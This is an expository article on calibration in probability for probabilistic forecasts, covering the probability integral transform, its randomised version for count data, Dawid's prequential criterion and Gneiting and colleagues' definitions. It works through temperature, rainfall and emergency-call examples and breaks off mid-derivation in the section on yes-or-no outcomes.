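# Calibration in Probability for Predictive Distributions

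## Predictive distributions and the probability integral transform

Calibration in probability is a property of probabilistic forecasts, which give a probability distribution over the possible values of a quantity not yet observed, rather than a single value. Meteorologists issue such forecasts for temperature and wind speed, the Bank of England for inflation, and financial risk managers for the value of a portfolio. Each forecast gives a probability for every threshold, such as a 10% chance that tomorrow is warmer than 22.6 °C and a 50% chance that it is warmer than 20 °C. Forecasts are calibrated in probability if outcomes fall below the stated 10% quantile 10% of the time, below the stated median half the time, and likewise at every other level.

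Anyone who acts on a stated probability, for example to decide how much reserve power or capital to hold, relies on it being calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Vovk (2020), in *Conformal predictive distributions*, calls this the most fundamental validity property of a probabilistic forecast, but it is a limited one, since forecasters with very little information can have it. Statisticians check it with the probability integral transform (PIT), a method much older than its name. In 1984, Philip Dawid based a test for sequences of forecasts on the PIT.

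### A forecast and its transform

Suppose a forecaster issues the normal distribution with mean 20 and standard deviation 2, N(20, 2²), as the predictive distribution for tomorrow's noon temperature in degrees Celsius. Its distribution function F gives the forecast probability F(y) that the temperature will be y or less, so F(20) = 0.5. The p-quantile, F⁻¹(p), is the smallest y for which F(y) is at least p. Here the 5% quantile is about 16.7, the 90% quantile about 22.6 and the 95% quantile about 23.3.

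The next day the temperature turns out to be 23, which is one and a half standard deviations above the forecast mean. The PIT is the value of F at that outcome:

F(23) = Φ((23 − 20)/2) = Φ(1.5) ≈ 0.933,

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal. The forecast had put 93.3% of its probability on temperatures no higher than the one that occurred. The PIT has no units and always lies between 0 and 1, so an analyst can pool the values from a settled week in July with those from a stormy one in November, or even temperatures with wind speeds.

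### Why the transform is uniform

If the forecast is right, meaning that the outcome Y has the distribution function F, and if F is continuous, then F(Y) is uniform on [0, 1]. To prove this, let u be any number between 0 and 1, and let q = F⁻¹(u). By the definition of the quantile, F(y) < u exactly when y < q, so P(F(Y) < u) = P(Y < q). Because F is continuous, P(Y < q) = F(q) = u. This holds for every u between 0 and 1, so F(Y) is uniform. The proof does not require F to be normal.

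Researchers usually credit this fact to Rosenblatt (1952), though Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, trace the transform back at least to Pearson (1933). Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal calibrators*, find a stronger statement in a 1937 book on sums of random variables by Lévy, whom Rosenblatt cited. Lévy's statement is that, for a sequence of outcomes, the true conditional distribution functions give PIT values that are independent as well as uniform.

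The converse also holds for a single fixed F. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, give a proof that takes one line. If F(Y) is uniform, then for any x

F(x) = P(F(Y) < F(x)) ≤ P(Y < x) ≤ P(Y ≤ x) ≤ P(F(Y) ≤ F(x)) = F(x).

The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal too, and P(Y ≤ x) = F(x). A forecaster who issues the same distribution every day therefore has uniform PIT values only if that distribution is the true distribution of the outcomes. If the forecasts vary from day to day, uniformity no longer implies that each forecast was right, because errors on some days can cancel errors on others in the pooled PIT values.

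### Coverage below every quantile

Uniformity of the PIT may look like a mathematician's requirement, but for continuous and strictly increasing F it is the same thing as the promise about quantiles. In that case Y ≤ F⁻¹(p) exactly when F(Y) ≤ p, since applying F to both sides of the first inequality gives the second and applying F⁻¹ leads back. Therefore

P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = P(F(Y) ≤ p).

The left-hand side is the coverage of the p-quantile, the probability that the outcome falls at or below it. It equals p at every level exactly when the right-hand side does, that is, when the PIT is uniform. The two inequalities hold in the same cases, so the equivalence still holds when the forecast changes daily. If the PIT is uniform, the outcome also lies between any two quantiles with probability equal to the difference of their levels, for example 0.5 for the 20% and 70% quantiles.

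In practice, many people check only the central intervals, which leave equal forecast probability on either side. The central 90% interval of N(20, 2²), for example, runs from 16.7 to 23.3. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) describes coverage of such intervals as the working definition of calibration in machine learning. This definition appeals to engineers because "95% of outcomes should fall in the 95% interval" is already a specification. But correct coverage of the central intervals, even at every level, is a weaker requirement than correct coverage of all the intervals.

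To see this, suppose the PIT has the density

h(u) = 1 + c(u − 1/2), with c between −2 and 2 and not zero.

The central interval at level λ corresponds to PIT values between (1 − λ)/2 and (1 + λ)/2. This range is symmetric about 1/2, so the tilt c(u − 1/2) contributes as much on one side as it takes away on the other, and the integral of h over the range is exactly λ. Every central interval has its nominal coverage. The quantiles do not, since integrating h from 0 to p gives

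P(F(Y) ≤ p) = p − (c/2)·p(1 − p).

With c = 1, the outcome falls below the forecast median only 37.5% of the time. It falls below the central 90% interval 2.6% of the time and above it 7.4% of the time. The total miss rate is 10%, as it should be for a 90% interval, but almost three quarters of the misses are on the warm side.

When c = 2, the density is 2u, which is the density of the larger of two independent uniform numbers. So if the temperature always behaved like the warmer of two independent draws from N(20, 2²), the forecasts would be too cold by more than a degree on average, but they would pass a check of central intervals at every level. Such a check depends only on how far the PIT lies from 1/2, not on the direction.

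The fix is to count the misses on each side separately. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) requires the outcome to fall below a central interval at level 1 − α with probability α/2 and above it with probability α/2. If this holds for every α, all the quantiles have correct coverage and the PIT is uniform. The R package presented in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) plots the coverage of central intervals and the coverage of quantiles separately, and only the quantile plot would reveal the cold bias. Someone who cares about one tail, such as a flood planner or a bank, should look at the quantiles.

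### Forecasts with jumps

The proof of uniformity replaced P(Y < q) with F(q), which requires F to be continuous. This step fails for forecasts of counts. Suppose the forecast for the number of emergency calls in an hour is a Poisson distribution with mean 2. Its distribution function jumps at 0, 1, 2 and so on, taking values that start with 0.135, 0.406, 0.677, 0.857 and 0.947. F(Y) can take only these values, however good the forecast is. It is at most 0.5 only when Y is 0 or 1. If the forecast is correct, this has probability 0.406, and the mean of F(Y) is about 0.60. Both figures would be 0.5 for a uniform variable. An analyst who read these raw values as PIT values would wrongly conclude that the correct forecasts were too low.

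Randomisation solves the problem. Write F(Y−) for the limit of F just below the outcome, and let V be a uniform random number independent of both forecast and outcome. The randomised PIT is

Z = F(Y−) + V·(F(Y) − F(Y−)).

If two calls come in, F jumps from 0.406 to 0.677 at the outcome, and Z is a random point between those values. Under the forecast, an outcome of 2 has probability 0.271, and the randomisation spreads this probability evenly over an interval of length 0.271, so Z has density 1 there. The same is true of every other count, and the intervals fill the range from 0 to 1 without overlap, so Z is uniform. Where F is continuous, the second term is zero and Z is the ordinary PIT, so the same formula also works for mixed cases such as rainfall. If a forecast gives a 70% chance of no rain, a dry day gives a random point between 0 and 0.7, and a wet day gives F(y).

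Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, credit the randomised PIT to Brockwell (2007) and extend it to forecasts that are themselves random. Probabilists know the randomised PIT as Rüschendorf's "distributional transform", which Oertel (2013) studies in *An analysis of the Rüschendorf transform*. Regression analysts use PIT values or close variants of them as residuals, and *Goodness of Fit of Probabilistic Regression Models* lists "randomized quantile residuals" and "universal residuals" among the names for these residuals.

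Two people with the same data will get different values of Z because their random draws differ, but the formula for Z is not arbitrary. In *Nonparametric predictive distributions based on conformal prediction*, Vovk, Shen and colleagues (2017) prove that the randomised PIT of F is the only function of the outcome and a uniform random number that increases with the outcome (and with the random number where outcomes tie) and is uniformly distributed when Y has distribution function F.

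When the predictive distribution has jumps, uniformity and quantile coverage are also no longer equivalent. A quantile of a count forecast usually has positive probability, so coverage cannot be exact, and the natural requirement is P(Y < F⁻¹(p)) ≤ p ≤ P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)). Resin and colleagues show that a uniform randomised PIT implies these inequalities at every level, but that the converse does not hold.

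Suppose a forecaster announces a 25% chance of rain on half of all days and 75% on the other half, but it rains on half the days of each kind. Code a dry day as 0 and a wet day as 1. The forecast median is then 0 on the 25% days and 1 on the 75% days. The outcome is strictly below the median on a quarter of all days and at or below it on three quarters, so the inequalities hold at p = 0.5. They also hold at all other levels. Yet neither stated probability matches the 50% frequency of rain. The randomised PIT reveals this miscalibration because it falls between 0.25 and 0.75 on only a third of the days, rather than half. For discrete outcomes, calibration in probability therefore requires more than acceptable quantiles, and its definition has to refer to the randomised PIT.

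### What one outcome can show, and sharpness

We can learn almost nothing about the temperature forecast from its PIT of 0.933. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get a value at least that high about once in fifteen days, and a uniform variable is equally likely to fall in any two parts of the interval that have the same length. Thorarinsdottir (2021), in the lecture slides *Forecast evaluation I*, states as a rule that calibration cannot be assessed from a single pair of forecast and observation. The main exception is an outcome to which the forecast gave no probability, which is enough to refute that forecast. Otherwise, calibration is a property of a series of forecasts and their outcomes or, in theoretical work, of the joint distribution of a random forecast and a random outcome.

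Gneiting and colleagues define sharpness as the concentration of the predictive distributions. It depends only on the forecasts, so it can be measured before any outcomes are known. They measure it by the width of the prediction intervals. The average width is enough when the widths are similar, but they prefer box plots when the widths vary a lot from case to case.

Two calibrated forecasters can differ widely in sharpness. Suppose that each day's temperature has the distribution N(m, 2²), where m depends on the morning's weather map and varies over the season as N(20, 1.5²). A meteorologist who reads the map issues N(m, 2²). A colleague who never looks at it issues the seasonal distribution N(20, 2.5²) every day, with variance 4 + 2.25 = 6.25. By the proof above, both have uniform PIT values, since the meteorologist's forecast is the true distribution given the map and the colleague's is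 the true distribution over the season as a whole. But the meteorologist's central 90% interval is 6.6 degrees wide and the colleague's is 8.2. Checking PIT uniformity can't distinguish the two forecasters, even though the narrower forecast is more useful for planning the next day.

Sharpness has no merit by itself, because a forecast of N(20, 0.1²) issued every day is extremely sharp but nearly always wrong. In *Probabilistic Forecasting*, Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014) therefore set the aim of forecasting as maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Vovk prefers the broader term "efficiency", which covers measures of a forecast's informativeness that may also depend on the outcomes.

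### The names of the property

Calibration in probability has several names. Gneiting and colleagues call it "probabilistic calibration", the usual term in statistics and meteorology, to distinguish it from other kinds of calibration they define. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, use the same term, credit the idea to Dawid, and give "reliability" as another word for calibration in general. *Conformal calibrators* calls a method "calibrated in probability" if its PIT, randomised if necessary, is uniform, and cites Gneiting and Katzfuss for the notion. *Nonparametric predictive distributions based on conformal prediction* calls the same requirement "validity" and notes that Gneiting and Katzfuss call it probabilistic calibration. Some writers also use "reliability" and "validity" more loosely.

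The term "predictive distribution" is itself a more serious source of confusion. Most forecasters use it for any distribution issued for a future quantity, good or bad. Shen, Liu and Xie, whose 2018 work on predictive inference shaped much of the later literature, include a uniform PIT in the definition, so an uncalibrated distribution is not a predictive distribution in their sense. Vovk and his co-authors adopted this requirement in 2017, but in 2019 they removed it from the definition and stated calibration in probability as a separate condition. A theorem that some method "yields a predictive distribution" may therefore guarantee calibration or not, depending on the definition the paper uses.

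## Dawid's criterion for judging a sequence of forecasts

Dawid came to the PIT from a simpler problem, the calibration of probabilities for yes-or-no events such as rain. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), he called a forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, about 30% of the events given a probability of 30% occur, and likewise for every other stated probability. Two years later he extended the idea to forecasts of whole distributions.

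### Calibration in place of a true probability

To check yes-or-no forecasts of rain, an analyst groups the days by stated probability and compares the frequency of rain in each group with that probability. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) shows a plot of this kind from Dawid's work, for 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts by a Chicago forecaster from 1972 to 1976. The forecasts are well calibrated.

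Calibration compares the stated probabilities only with what happened. Comparing each forecast with the true probability of rain on that day would require defining that probability, which is difficult. Roberts proposed in 1968 to define it as the long-run frequency of rain on days that were identical, at the time of the forecast, in all relevant respects. Dawid doubted that anyone could select such days in practice, or that different forecasters would agree on the selection. A forecaster who counts only air pressure as relevant would group the days differently from one who also counts wind, and each grouping would give its own "true" probability for tomorrow.

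Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, likewise treats probability in general as a purely theoretical term with no direct counterpart in the physical world. A probabilistic theory can still be refuted, because it gives some events, such as long-run calibration, probability 1, and observation can show that one of them did not happen.

The 1982 paper proves this for a forecaster whose probabilities all come from one joint distribution Π over everything he might observe, so that each forecast is a conditional probability given what he knew the day before. Someone picks a test set of days by any rule that uses only information the forecaster had before the outcome, since a rule that used the outcome could select only the dry days. Then, with probability 1 under Π, the difference between the average stated probability in the test set and the frequency of the event tends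 to zero as the set grows.

This freedom to choose the test set is important because calibration over all days together is a weak requirement. Suppose it rains every other day and the forecaster says 50% every day. The overall frequency of rain matches his forecasts. But it always rains the day after a dry day, so he fails on the test set made up of those days.

The theorem has an awkward consequence for the forecaster himself. Each day he states a median for tomorrow's maximum temperature in Denver. Whatever has happened so far, he gives probability 1/2 to a temperature above that median, so under his own distribution these events are independent, like tosses of a fair coin. If 80% of several hundred temperatures then exceed their medians, other people can conclude that the outcomes discredit his forecasts, but he has to regard the result as an extraordinary coincidence and keep forecasting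 as before. Dawid saw this as a serious problem for the theory that rational belief requires only coherence, which means obeying the laws of probability.

### From medians to whole distributions

The argument about medians works for any other quantile. If the forecaster states a p-quantile each day, the events that the outcome falls at or below it are independent under his own distribution, and each has probability p. If he issues a complete continuous distribution Fᵢ for the outcome Xᵢ, the PIT covers all levels at once.

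Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, proposed a general approach to statistics based on sequences of forecasts, which he called "prequential", a blend of "predictive" (or "probabilistic") and "sequential". His later lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, set out the procedure. At each step, the forecaster, who has seen X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁, issues a forecast for Xᵢ and then observes Xᵢ. After n steps, an analyst compares the n forecasts with the n outcomes.

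The analyst doesn't need to know whether the forecasts come from a fixed probability model, from a model whose parameters the forecaster re-estimates after every outcome, or from no system at all, as with day-by-day weather forecasts. Under Dawid's prequential principle, the assessment should depend only on the forecasts the forecaster issued and the outcomes that occurred, not on what he would have forecast if the outcomes had been different.

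### Independent and uniform PIT values

The criterion for whole distributions rests on a theorem. Let the outcomes X₁, X₂, … have any joint distribution P, and let each forecast be the conditional distribution of the next outcome given the past,

Fᵢ(x) = P(Xᵢ ≤ x | X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁).

If every Fᵢ is continuous, the PIT values Uᵢ = Fᵢ(Xᵢ) are independent and uniform on [0, 1], whatever P is.

The proof, which Pournaderi (2026), in *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests*, sketches in a few lines, conditions on the past. Once the values of X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁ are known, Fᵢ is a fixed continuous distribution function, and it is the distribution of Xᵢ given that past. The proof for a single forecast then applies and gives

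P(Uᵢ ≤ u | X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁) = u.

The right-hand side does not involve the past outcomes, so Uᵢ is uniform and independent of them. The earlier PIT values U₁, …, Uᵢ₋₁ are functions of those outcomes, so Uᵢ is independent of them as well. Applying this to the last value, then to the one before it, and so on down to the first gives

P(U₁ ≤ u₁, …, Uₙ ≤ uₙ) = uₙ · P(U₁ ≤ u₁, …, Uₙ₋₁ ≤ uₙ₋₁) = … = u₁u₂⋯uₙ,

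which is the joint distribution function of n independent uniform variables.

The outcomes need not be independent. Suppose xᵢ, the departure of day i's temperature from the seasonal average, is half the previous day's departure plus an independent N(0, 1) disturbance. Temperatures on successive days then have a correlation of 0.5. A forecaster who issues N(0.5xᵢ₋₁, 1) has the PIT value Φ(xᵢ − 0.5xᵢ₋₁), which depends only on day i's disturbance, so her PIT values are independent.

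Her colleague ignores yesterday's temperature and always issues the long-run distribution N(0, 4/3). His PIT values are also uniform, but they are not independent. After a temperature above his median, the next one is also above the median two thirds of the time instead of half. He therefore fails Dawid's criterion, which requires independence as well as uniformity, but he is calibrated in probability under the definition Gneiting and Katzfuss later used, which does not require independence.

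Lévy stated the theorem in 1937, and Rosenblatt gave it for the k coordinates of a random vector in *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation* (1952). He wanted to test whether a sample of vectors came from a given distribution. For single numbers, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the largest gap between the sample's distribution function and the hypothesized one. If the hypothesis is true, the statistic has the same distribution whichever continuous distribution is being tested, but this fails in two or more dimensions. Rosenblatt's transformation turns every such problem into a test of uniformity on a cube. In Dawid's setting, successive outcomes take the place of the coordinates.

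Rosenblatt noted as a drawback that a vector with k coordinates has k! possible orderings, so an experimenter could try them all and report the one with the most convenient result. The order can make a large difference, as Pournaderi shows with two standard normal variables that have a correlation of 0.9 and observed values of 2 and 0. The PIT values are 0.977 and 0.000018 if the first variable comes first, and 0.5 and 0.999998 if it comes second. The theorem holds for either order, but a test that looks only for very small values would detect the anomaly only in the first order. Forecasts of successive days are ordered by time, so the experimenter doesn't have this choice.

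### What validity means

In his slides, Dawid describes testing the observed PIT values for uniformity and independence as testing the "validity" of the forecasts. Validity here means that the forecasts agree with the outcomes. Forecasts can be valid even if the forecaster's theory of the weather is false or he has no theory.

Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability* (1999), describe the agreement of forecasts with outcomes using a game between a forecaster and a player called Nature. The forecaster issues a forecast Fᵢ by any method he likes. If Nature colludes with him, it draws the outcome Xᵢ at random from Fᵢ, and the forecasts are then as good as possible. The hypothesis being tested is that the actual outcomes arose as if Nature had drawn them this way.

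An analyst can test the forecasts without knowing P. Suppose the forecaster uses a fixed rule to turn past outcomes into the next forecast. Drawing each outcome at random from its forecast gives a joint distribution P for the whole sequence, and each forecast is the conditional distribution of the next outcome under P. A different rule would give a different P, but by the theorem the PIT values are independent and uniform under any such P, so the analyst doesn't need to know which rule the forecaster used.

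The result holds whatever P is, but only if the same P governs both the forecasts and the outcomes, so forecasts can still fail if the weather does not follow P. If the forecaster issues N(20, 2²) every day while temperatures follow N(22, 2²), no single P governs both, and the PIT values cluster near 1.

Failing a test counts against the forecasts, but passing one does not prove them right. Dawid explicitly follows Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory can survive attempts to refute it but can never be proven. For yes-or-no events, Dawid (1985) proves in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* that any two sequences of forecasts that meet his calibration criterion must agree in the long run. The criterion requires calibration on every test set that a computable rule could select from the information available before each outcome, and no finite record can settle whether forecasts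 meet it.

### The weak and the strong principle

Dawid and Vovk distinguish two forms of the prequential principle. Vovk and Shen point out in *Prequential Randomness* that the weak form is the original 1984 rule.

One measure that breaks this rule compares outcomes with the probabilities the forecaster would have given before seeing any data. Suppose he believes that a coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. After r heads in n tosses, his probability for heads on the next toss is (r + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, these forecasts approach 0.9 and are well calibrated. But before the first toss, his probability for heads on any given toss was 1/2. Under this measure, his forecasts would score as poorly calibrated because the 90% frequency differs from 1/2, a probability he had long since revised. The analyst also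 could not compute the measure from the issued forecasts, since different joint distributions can produce the same forecasts along the observed sequence but different probabilities in advance.

The analyst next turns the measure of agreement into a statement such as "a discrepancy this large has probability 0.01". That probability normally depends on P. The strong principle requires it to be the same, at least approximately in long sequences, for every P that could govern both forecasts and outcomes.

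For yes-or-no events, this relies on a normal approximation. Dawid and Vovk add up the differences xᵢ − pᵢ between outcomes, coded 0 or 1, and stated probabilities. They stop when the sum of the forecast variances pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) exceeds a large number B, then divide the sum of the differences by √B. If the forecasts are valid, the result is approximately standard normal for practically any P. For continuous outcomes, the PIT needs no approximation because its values are exactly independent and uniform for every P and every sample size. Any significance level computed from them alone therefore satisfies both principles.

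In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid described the principle as "rather vague" and more of a meta-principle than a precise rule. Its practical appeal is clearest for forecasts that don't come from an explicit system. If a weather forecaster relies on judgement, nobody can say what she would have forecast last Tuesday if Monday had been dry, so a method that requires this information can't be used to evaluate her.

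### Identical forecasts, different significance levels

Dawid and Vovk use an example to show how an ordinary significance test can violate the strong principle. They consider two models for a sequence of continuous outcomes, both with X₁ distributed as N(0, 4/3). In the autoregressive model, each later outcome depends on the one before, with Xᵢ distributed as N(0.5Xᵢ₋₁, 1). In the independent model, each later outcome is drawn independently from N(2, 1).

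Now suppose that every outcome is 4. The autoregressive model gives N(0.5 × 4, 1) = N(2, 1) as its forecast for every outcome after the first. The independent model gives N(2, 1) whatever the outcomes are, so the two sequences of forecasts are identical.

An analyst tests each model by the probability it gives to a last value Xₙ greater than the observed 4. Under the autoregressive model, the distribution of Xₙ before any data is N(0, 4/3), since a variance of 4/3 at one step gives 0.25 × 4/3 + 1 = 4/3 at the next. The value 4 is then √12 ≈ 3.46 standard deviations above the mean, compared with only 2 under the independent model.

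| | Autoregressive model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for X₁ | N(0, 4/3) | N(0, 4/3) |
| Forecast for each later outcome | N(2, 1) | N(2, 1) |
| Distribution of Xₙ before any data (n > 1) | N(0, 4/3) | N(2, 1) |
| Significance level of Xₙ = 4 | 0.00027 | 0.023 |
| PIT values | 0.9997, then 0.977 each time | 0.9997, then 0.977 each time |

The significance levels differ by a factor of more than 80, although the forecasts and outcomes are the same. The difference comes entirely from sequences that did not occur. Under the autoregressive model, outcomes usually stay near 0, and a forecast of N(2, 1) follows an unusually high value the day before. The test counts the whole climb from 0 to 4 as evidence against the model, even though the model's last forecast was already based on yesterday's 4.

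Under both models, the PIT values are Φ(√12) ≈ 0.9997 for the first outcome and Φ(2) ≈ 0.977 for every later one. Any test based on these values therefore gives both models the same bad result. If the forecasts were valid, the probability of five values in a row being 0.977 or higher would be about 6 in a billion.

Whether a test on the raw outcomes has this defect depends on the statistic. Dawid and Vovk note that the sum of the outcomes gives the two models the same significance level in long sequences. The sum has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 2√n under the autoregressive model, and a mean of about 2n and a standard deviation of about √n under the independent model. The observed sum of 4n is therefore about 2√n standard deviations above the mean under both models.

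The two models would give very different forecasts after an outcome of 0, so someone choosing a model for next year has good reason to consider more than past forecasts. The observed data cannot settle the choice, because a model's likelihood is the product of its one-step forecast densities at the observed outcomes, and this product is the same for both models. A preference has to come from other knowledge, such as whether the quantity is likely to depend on its own past.

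### What the criterion assumes

The theorem applies to one-step-ahead forecasts, which the forecaster issues after seeing all earlier outcomes. Even correct forecasts for two days ahead can have dependent PIT values. In the temperature example, the correct two-day forecast is N(0.25xᵢ₋₂, 1.25), and its error is the disturbance on day i plus half the disturbance on day i − 1. Errors on neighbouring days share a disturbance, so they have a correlation of 0.4. The PIT values are still uniform, but a test of independence would wrongly reject these forecasts. The theorem does apply if only every second forecast is used, since those errors have no disturbance in common.

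The result also requires continuous distributions. For counts or rainfall, it still holds for the randomised PIT if the analyst draws a new uniform random number for each outcome, independently of everything else. *A powerful goodness-of-fit test using the probability integral transform of order statistics* (2025) states this general version and credits the proof to Brockwell (2007).

Finally, the forecaster and Nature must work from the same information. In the basic version, this is the record of past outcomes and forecasts. Dawid and Vovk also allow other information, such as temperatures when the forecast is for rain, if both players have it. They call this requirement the "super-strong" prequential principle. The proof hardly changes, except that one conditions on everything known before the outcome instead of past outcomes alone.

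The forecaster need not know everything that influences the weather. In the earlier example, one meteorologist reads the morning's weather map and a colleague issues N(20, 2.5²) every day. If the map's predicted means are independent from day to day, the colleague's forecast is the correct conditional distribution given past temperatures. His PIT values are then independent and uniform, and his forecasts are valid relative to the temperature record. They are not valid relative to the maps, because someone with the maps could pick out the days with a predicted mean above 20, when the temperature exceeds the colleague's median about 70% of the time.

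Dawid accepts that validity is relative to the forecaster's information. If forecasters had detailed enough information, the valid probabilities of rain might all be 0 or 1. He sees no contradiction between believing this and giving a 30% chance of rain based on the information available.

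## Gneiting and Katzfuss's definition for a random forecast and outcome

Dawid's criterion applies to one-step-ahead forecasts in time order. This excludes many forecasts, such as those for two days ahead, for a hundred sites on the same morning or for different hospital patients. Gneiting and colleagues therefore let the index of a forecast stand for time, place or subject, and the forecaster need not see one outcome before issuing the next forecast. Their definition of calibration requires PIT values to be uniform but doesn't require them to be independent.

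### Calibration as a long-run average

In their framework, nature picks a distribution Gₜ on each occasion t, the forecaster issues a predictive distribution Fₜ, and the outcome is a random draw from Gₜ. Nature knows at least as much as the forecaster. Nobody observes Gₜ, which serves only to define what good forecasts are. Both distribution functions are continuous and strictly increasing. The forecasts are calibrated in probability if, for every p between 0 and 1,

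(1/n)·[G₁(F₁⁻¹(p)) + … + Gₙ(Fₙ⁻¹(p))] → p as n → ∞.

Here Fₜ⁻¹(p) is the forecaster's p-quantile on occasion t, and Gₜ(Fₜ⁻¹(p)) is the true probability that the outcome falls at or below it. The condition therefore requires this probability to average out to p across occasions, though it can be higher or lower on any single occasion.

Suppose temperatures follow N(20, 2²) every day, and a forecaster tosses a coin each morning to choose between forecasting N(21, 2²) and N(19, 2²). The coverage of his median is 69% on the warm-biased days and 31% on the others, which averages to 50%. The coverage of his 90% quantile is 96% on the warm-biased days and 78% on the others, which averages to only 87%, so he is not calibrated in probability.

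Gneiting and colleagues define two other modes of calibration. Marginal calibration requires the long-run average of the forecasts Fₜ(x) to equal the long-run average of nature's distributions Gₜ(x) at every x. Both limits must exist, and the common limit must be a proper distribution, with no probability escaping to infinity. For weather, this means the forecast climate equals the actual climate. The coin-tossing forecaster also fails this condition, because his average forecast has variance 5 and the true climate has variance 4.

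Exceedance calibration works with thresholds and requires, for every x,

(1/n)·[G₁⁻¹(F₁(x)) + … + Gₙ⁻¹(Fₙ(x))] → x as n → ∞.

Each term takes the forecast probability of an outcome below x and finds the threshold below which outcomes have that same probability under nature's distribution. For x = 22, the forecast N(21, 2²) gives a threshold of 21 and the forecast N(19, 2²) gives 23. The average is 22, and the same happens at every x, so the coin-tossing forecaster is exceedance calibrated although he fails the other two conditions. The three modes of calibration can occur in any combination.

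Exceedance calibration has no obvious version that can be computed from data, and Gneiting and Ranjan leave it out of their later definitions. For calibration in probability, an analyst can replace the unknown Gₜ(Fₜ⁻¹(p)) with 1 if the outcome is at or below the forecast's p-quantile and with 0 otherwise. The average is then the share of PIT values at or below p. Gneiting and colleagues prove that this share tends to p at every level if and only if the forecasts are calibrated in probability, provided that the dependence between outcomes vanishes as they get further apart.

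### One random forecast and one random outcome

Gneiting and Ranjan replaced the infinite sequence with a single random draw. They built on Murphy and Winkler's 1987 proposal to evaluate point forecasts through the joint distribution of forecast and observation. A prediction space is a probability model that contains a random predictive distribution F, a random outcome Y and a uniform random number V. It can also contain several forecasts F₁, …, Fₖ of the same outcome. Each forecaster has an information set, which is the collection of events that he can tell have happened or not, and his forecast may depend only on this information. V is independent of the outcome and the information sets together.

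In the earlier weather example, the model draws a mean m from N(20, 1.5²) and then a temperature Y from N(m, 2²). The meteorologist's forecast N(m, 2²) is random because m is.

Gneiting and Katzfuss formalise calibration in this setting. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, call F "probabilistically calibrated or PIT calibrated" if its randomised PIT, Z, is uniform on [0, 1]. Z has the same formula as for a fixed F, but F now varies along with Y and V, and Z must be uniform under their joint distribution. Marginal calibration becomes E[F(y)] = P(Y ≤ y) for every y.

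To connect the two definitions, let G be the distribution of Y given everything that nature knows. If F is continuous and strictly increasing, then

P(F(Y) ≤ p) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = E[G(F⁻¹(p))].

This definition uses an expectation where the 2007 definition uses a long-run average. If F is calibrated, repeated draws from the prediction space produce a sequence that is calibrated under the 2007 definition.

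The 2007 definition required continuous distributions, which excluded counts, rainfall and yes-or-no events. The new definition includes them by using the random number V. It also applies to a single forecasting occasion, so it does not need a long-run distribution of outcomes. Marginal calibration in the 2007 sense did, which meant that a forecaster could be right every day and still fail it. Suppose the temperature on day t is drawn from N(t, 1), so that the mean rises by one degree a day forever. A forecaster who issues exactly N(t, 1) each day fails because there is no long-run distribution to match.

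The treatment of information changed the most. In 2007, an ideal forecaster was one whose forecasts equalled nature's distributions, so only someone who knew as much as nature could be ideal. Gneiting and Ranjan call F ideal relative to an information set A if

F(y) = P(Y ≤ y | A) for every y.

The meteorologist is ideal relative to the weather map, while her colleague, who issues N(20, 2.5²) every day, is ideal relative to no information.

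The definition does not specify how successive forecasts are related. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) therefore calls the setting a "one-period prediction space" and extends it to dependent series.

### Ideal forecasts are calibrated

An ideal forecast, whatever its information set, is both marginally calibrated and calibrated in probability. The marginal part follows from averaging a conditional probability over the information:

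E[F(y)] = E[P(Y ≤ y | A)] = P(Y ≤ y).

For the PIT, we first condition on A. Given A, F is a fixed distribution and is also the distribution of Y, while V is still uniform and independent of Y. The result for a fixed forecast then gives P(Z ≤ z | A) = z, and averaging over A gives P(Z ≤ z) = z.

The intermediate step is stronger than the conclusion because the PIT is uniform whatever the information turns out to be, so nobody can use that information to predict whether the PIT will be high or low. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) describes calibration in probability as the version of this requirement that conditions on no information. Calibration in probability is therefore much weaker than being ideal.

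The theorem gives two ways to refute a claim that a forecast is ideal, and one can work where the other fails. Suppose a forecaster reads the weather map the wrong way round and issues N(40 − m, 2²), a forecast modelled on Gneiting and colleagues' "sign-biased" forecaster. Because 40 − m has the same distribution as m, the average forecast matches the climate exactly and the forecaster is marginally calibrated. But his errors have variance 4 + 4 × 2.25 = 13, not the 4 he states, so his central 90% intervals contain the temperature only 64% of the time. His PIT therefore isn't uniform, and he can't be ideal relative to any information set. Conversely, Gneiting and Ranjan use marginal calibration to show that the "unfocused" forecaster, whose PIT is uniform, isn't ideal.

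### Yes-or-no outcomes

Auto-calibration requires the outcome to follow the forecast issued, given that forecast:

P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y) for every y.

A user can then take each forecast at face value. For rain, this means that each stated probability matches how often it rains when that probability is given. An auto-calibrated forecast is ideal relative to the information in the forecast itself, so it is calibrated in probability. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that the converse also holds for yes-or-no outcomes, which they found surprising.

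To see why, code a dry day as 0 and a wet day as 1. Let x be the stated probability of rain and q(x) the actual frequency of rain on days with that forecast. A dry day gives a randomised PIT spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 − x, and a wet day gives one spread evenly over the rest. On days with forecast x, the PIT therefore has density (1 − q(x))/(1 − x) below the point 1 − x and q(x)/x above it. The step at that point has height

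q(x)/x − (1 − q(x))/(1 − x) = (q(x) − x)/(x(1 − x)).

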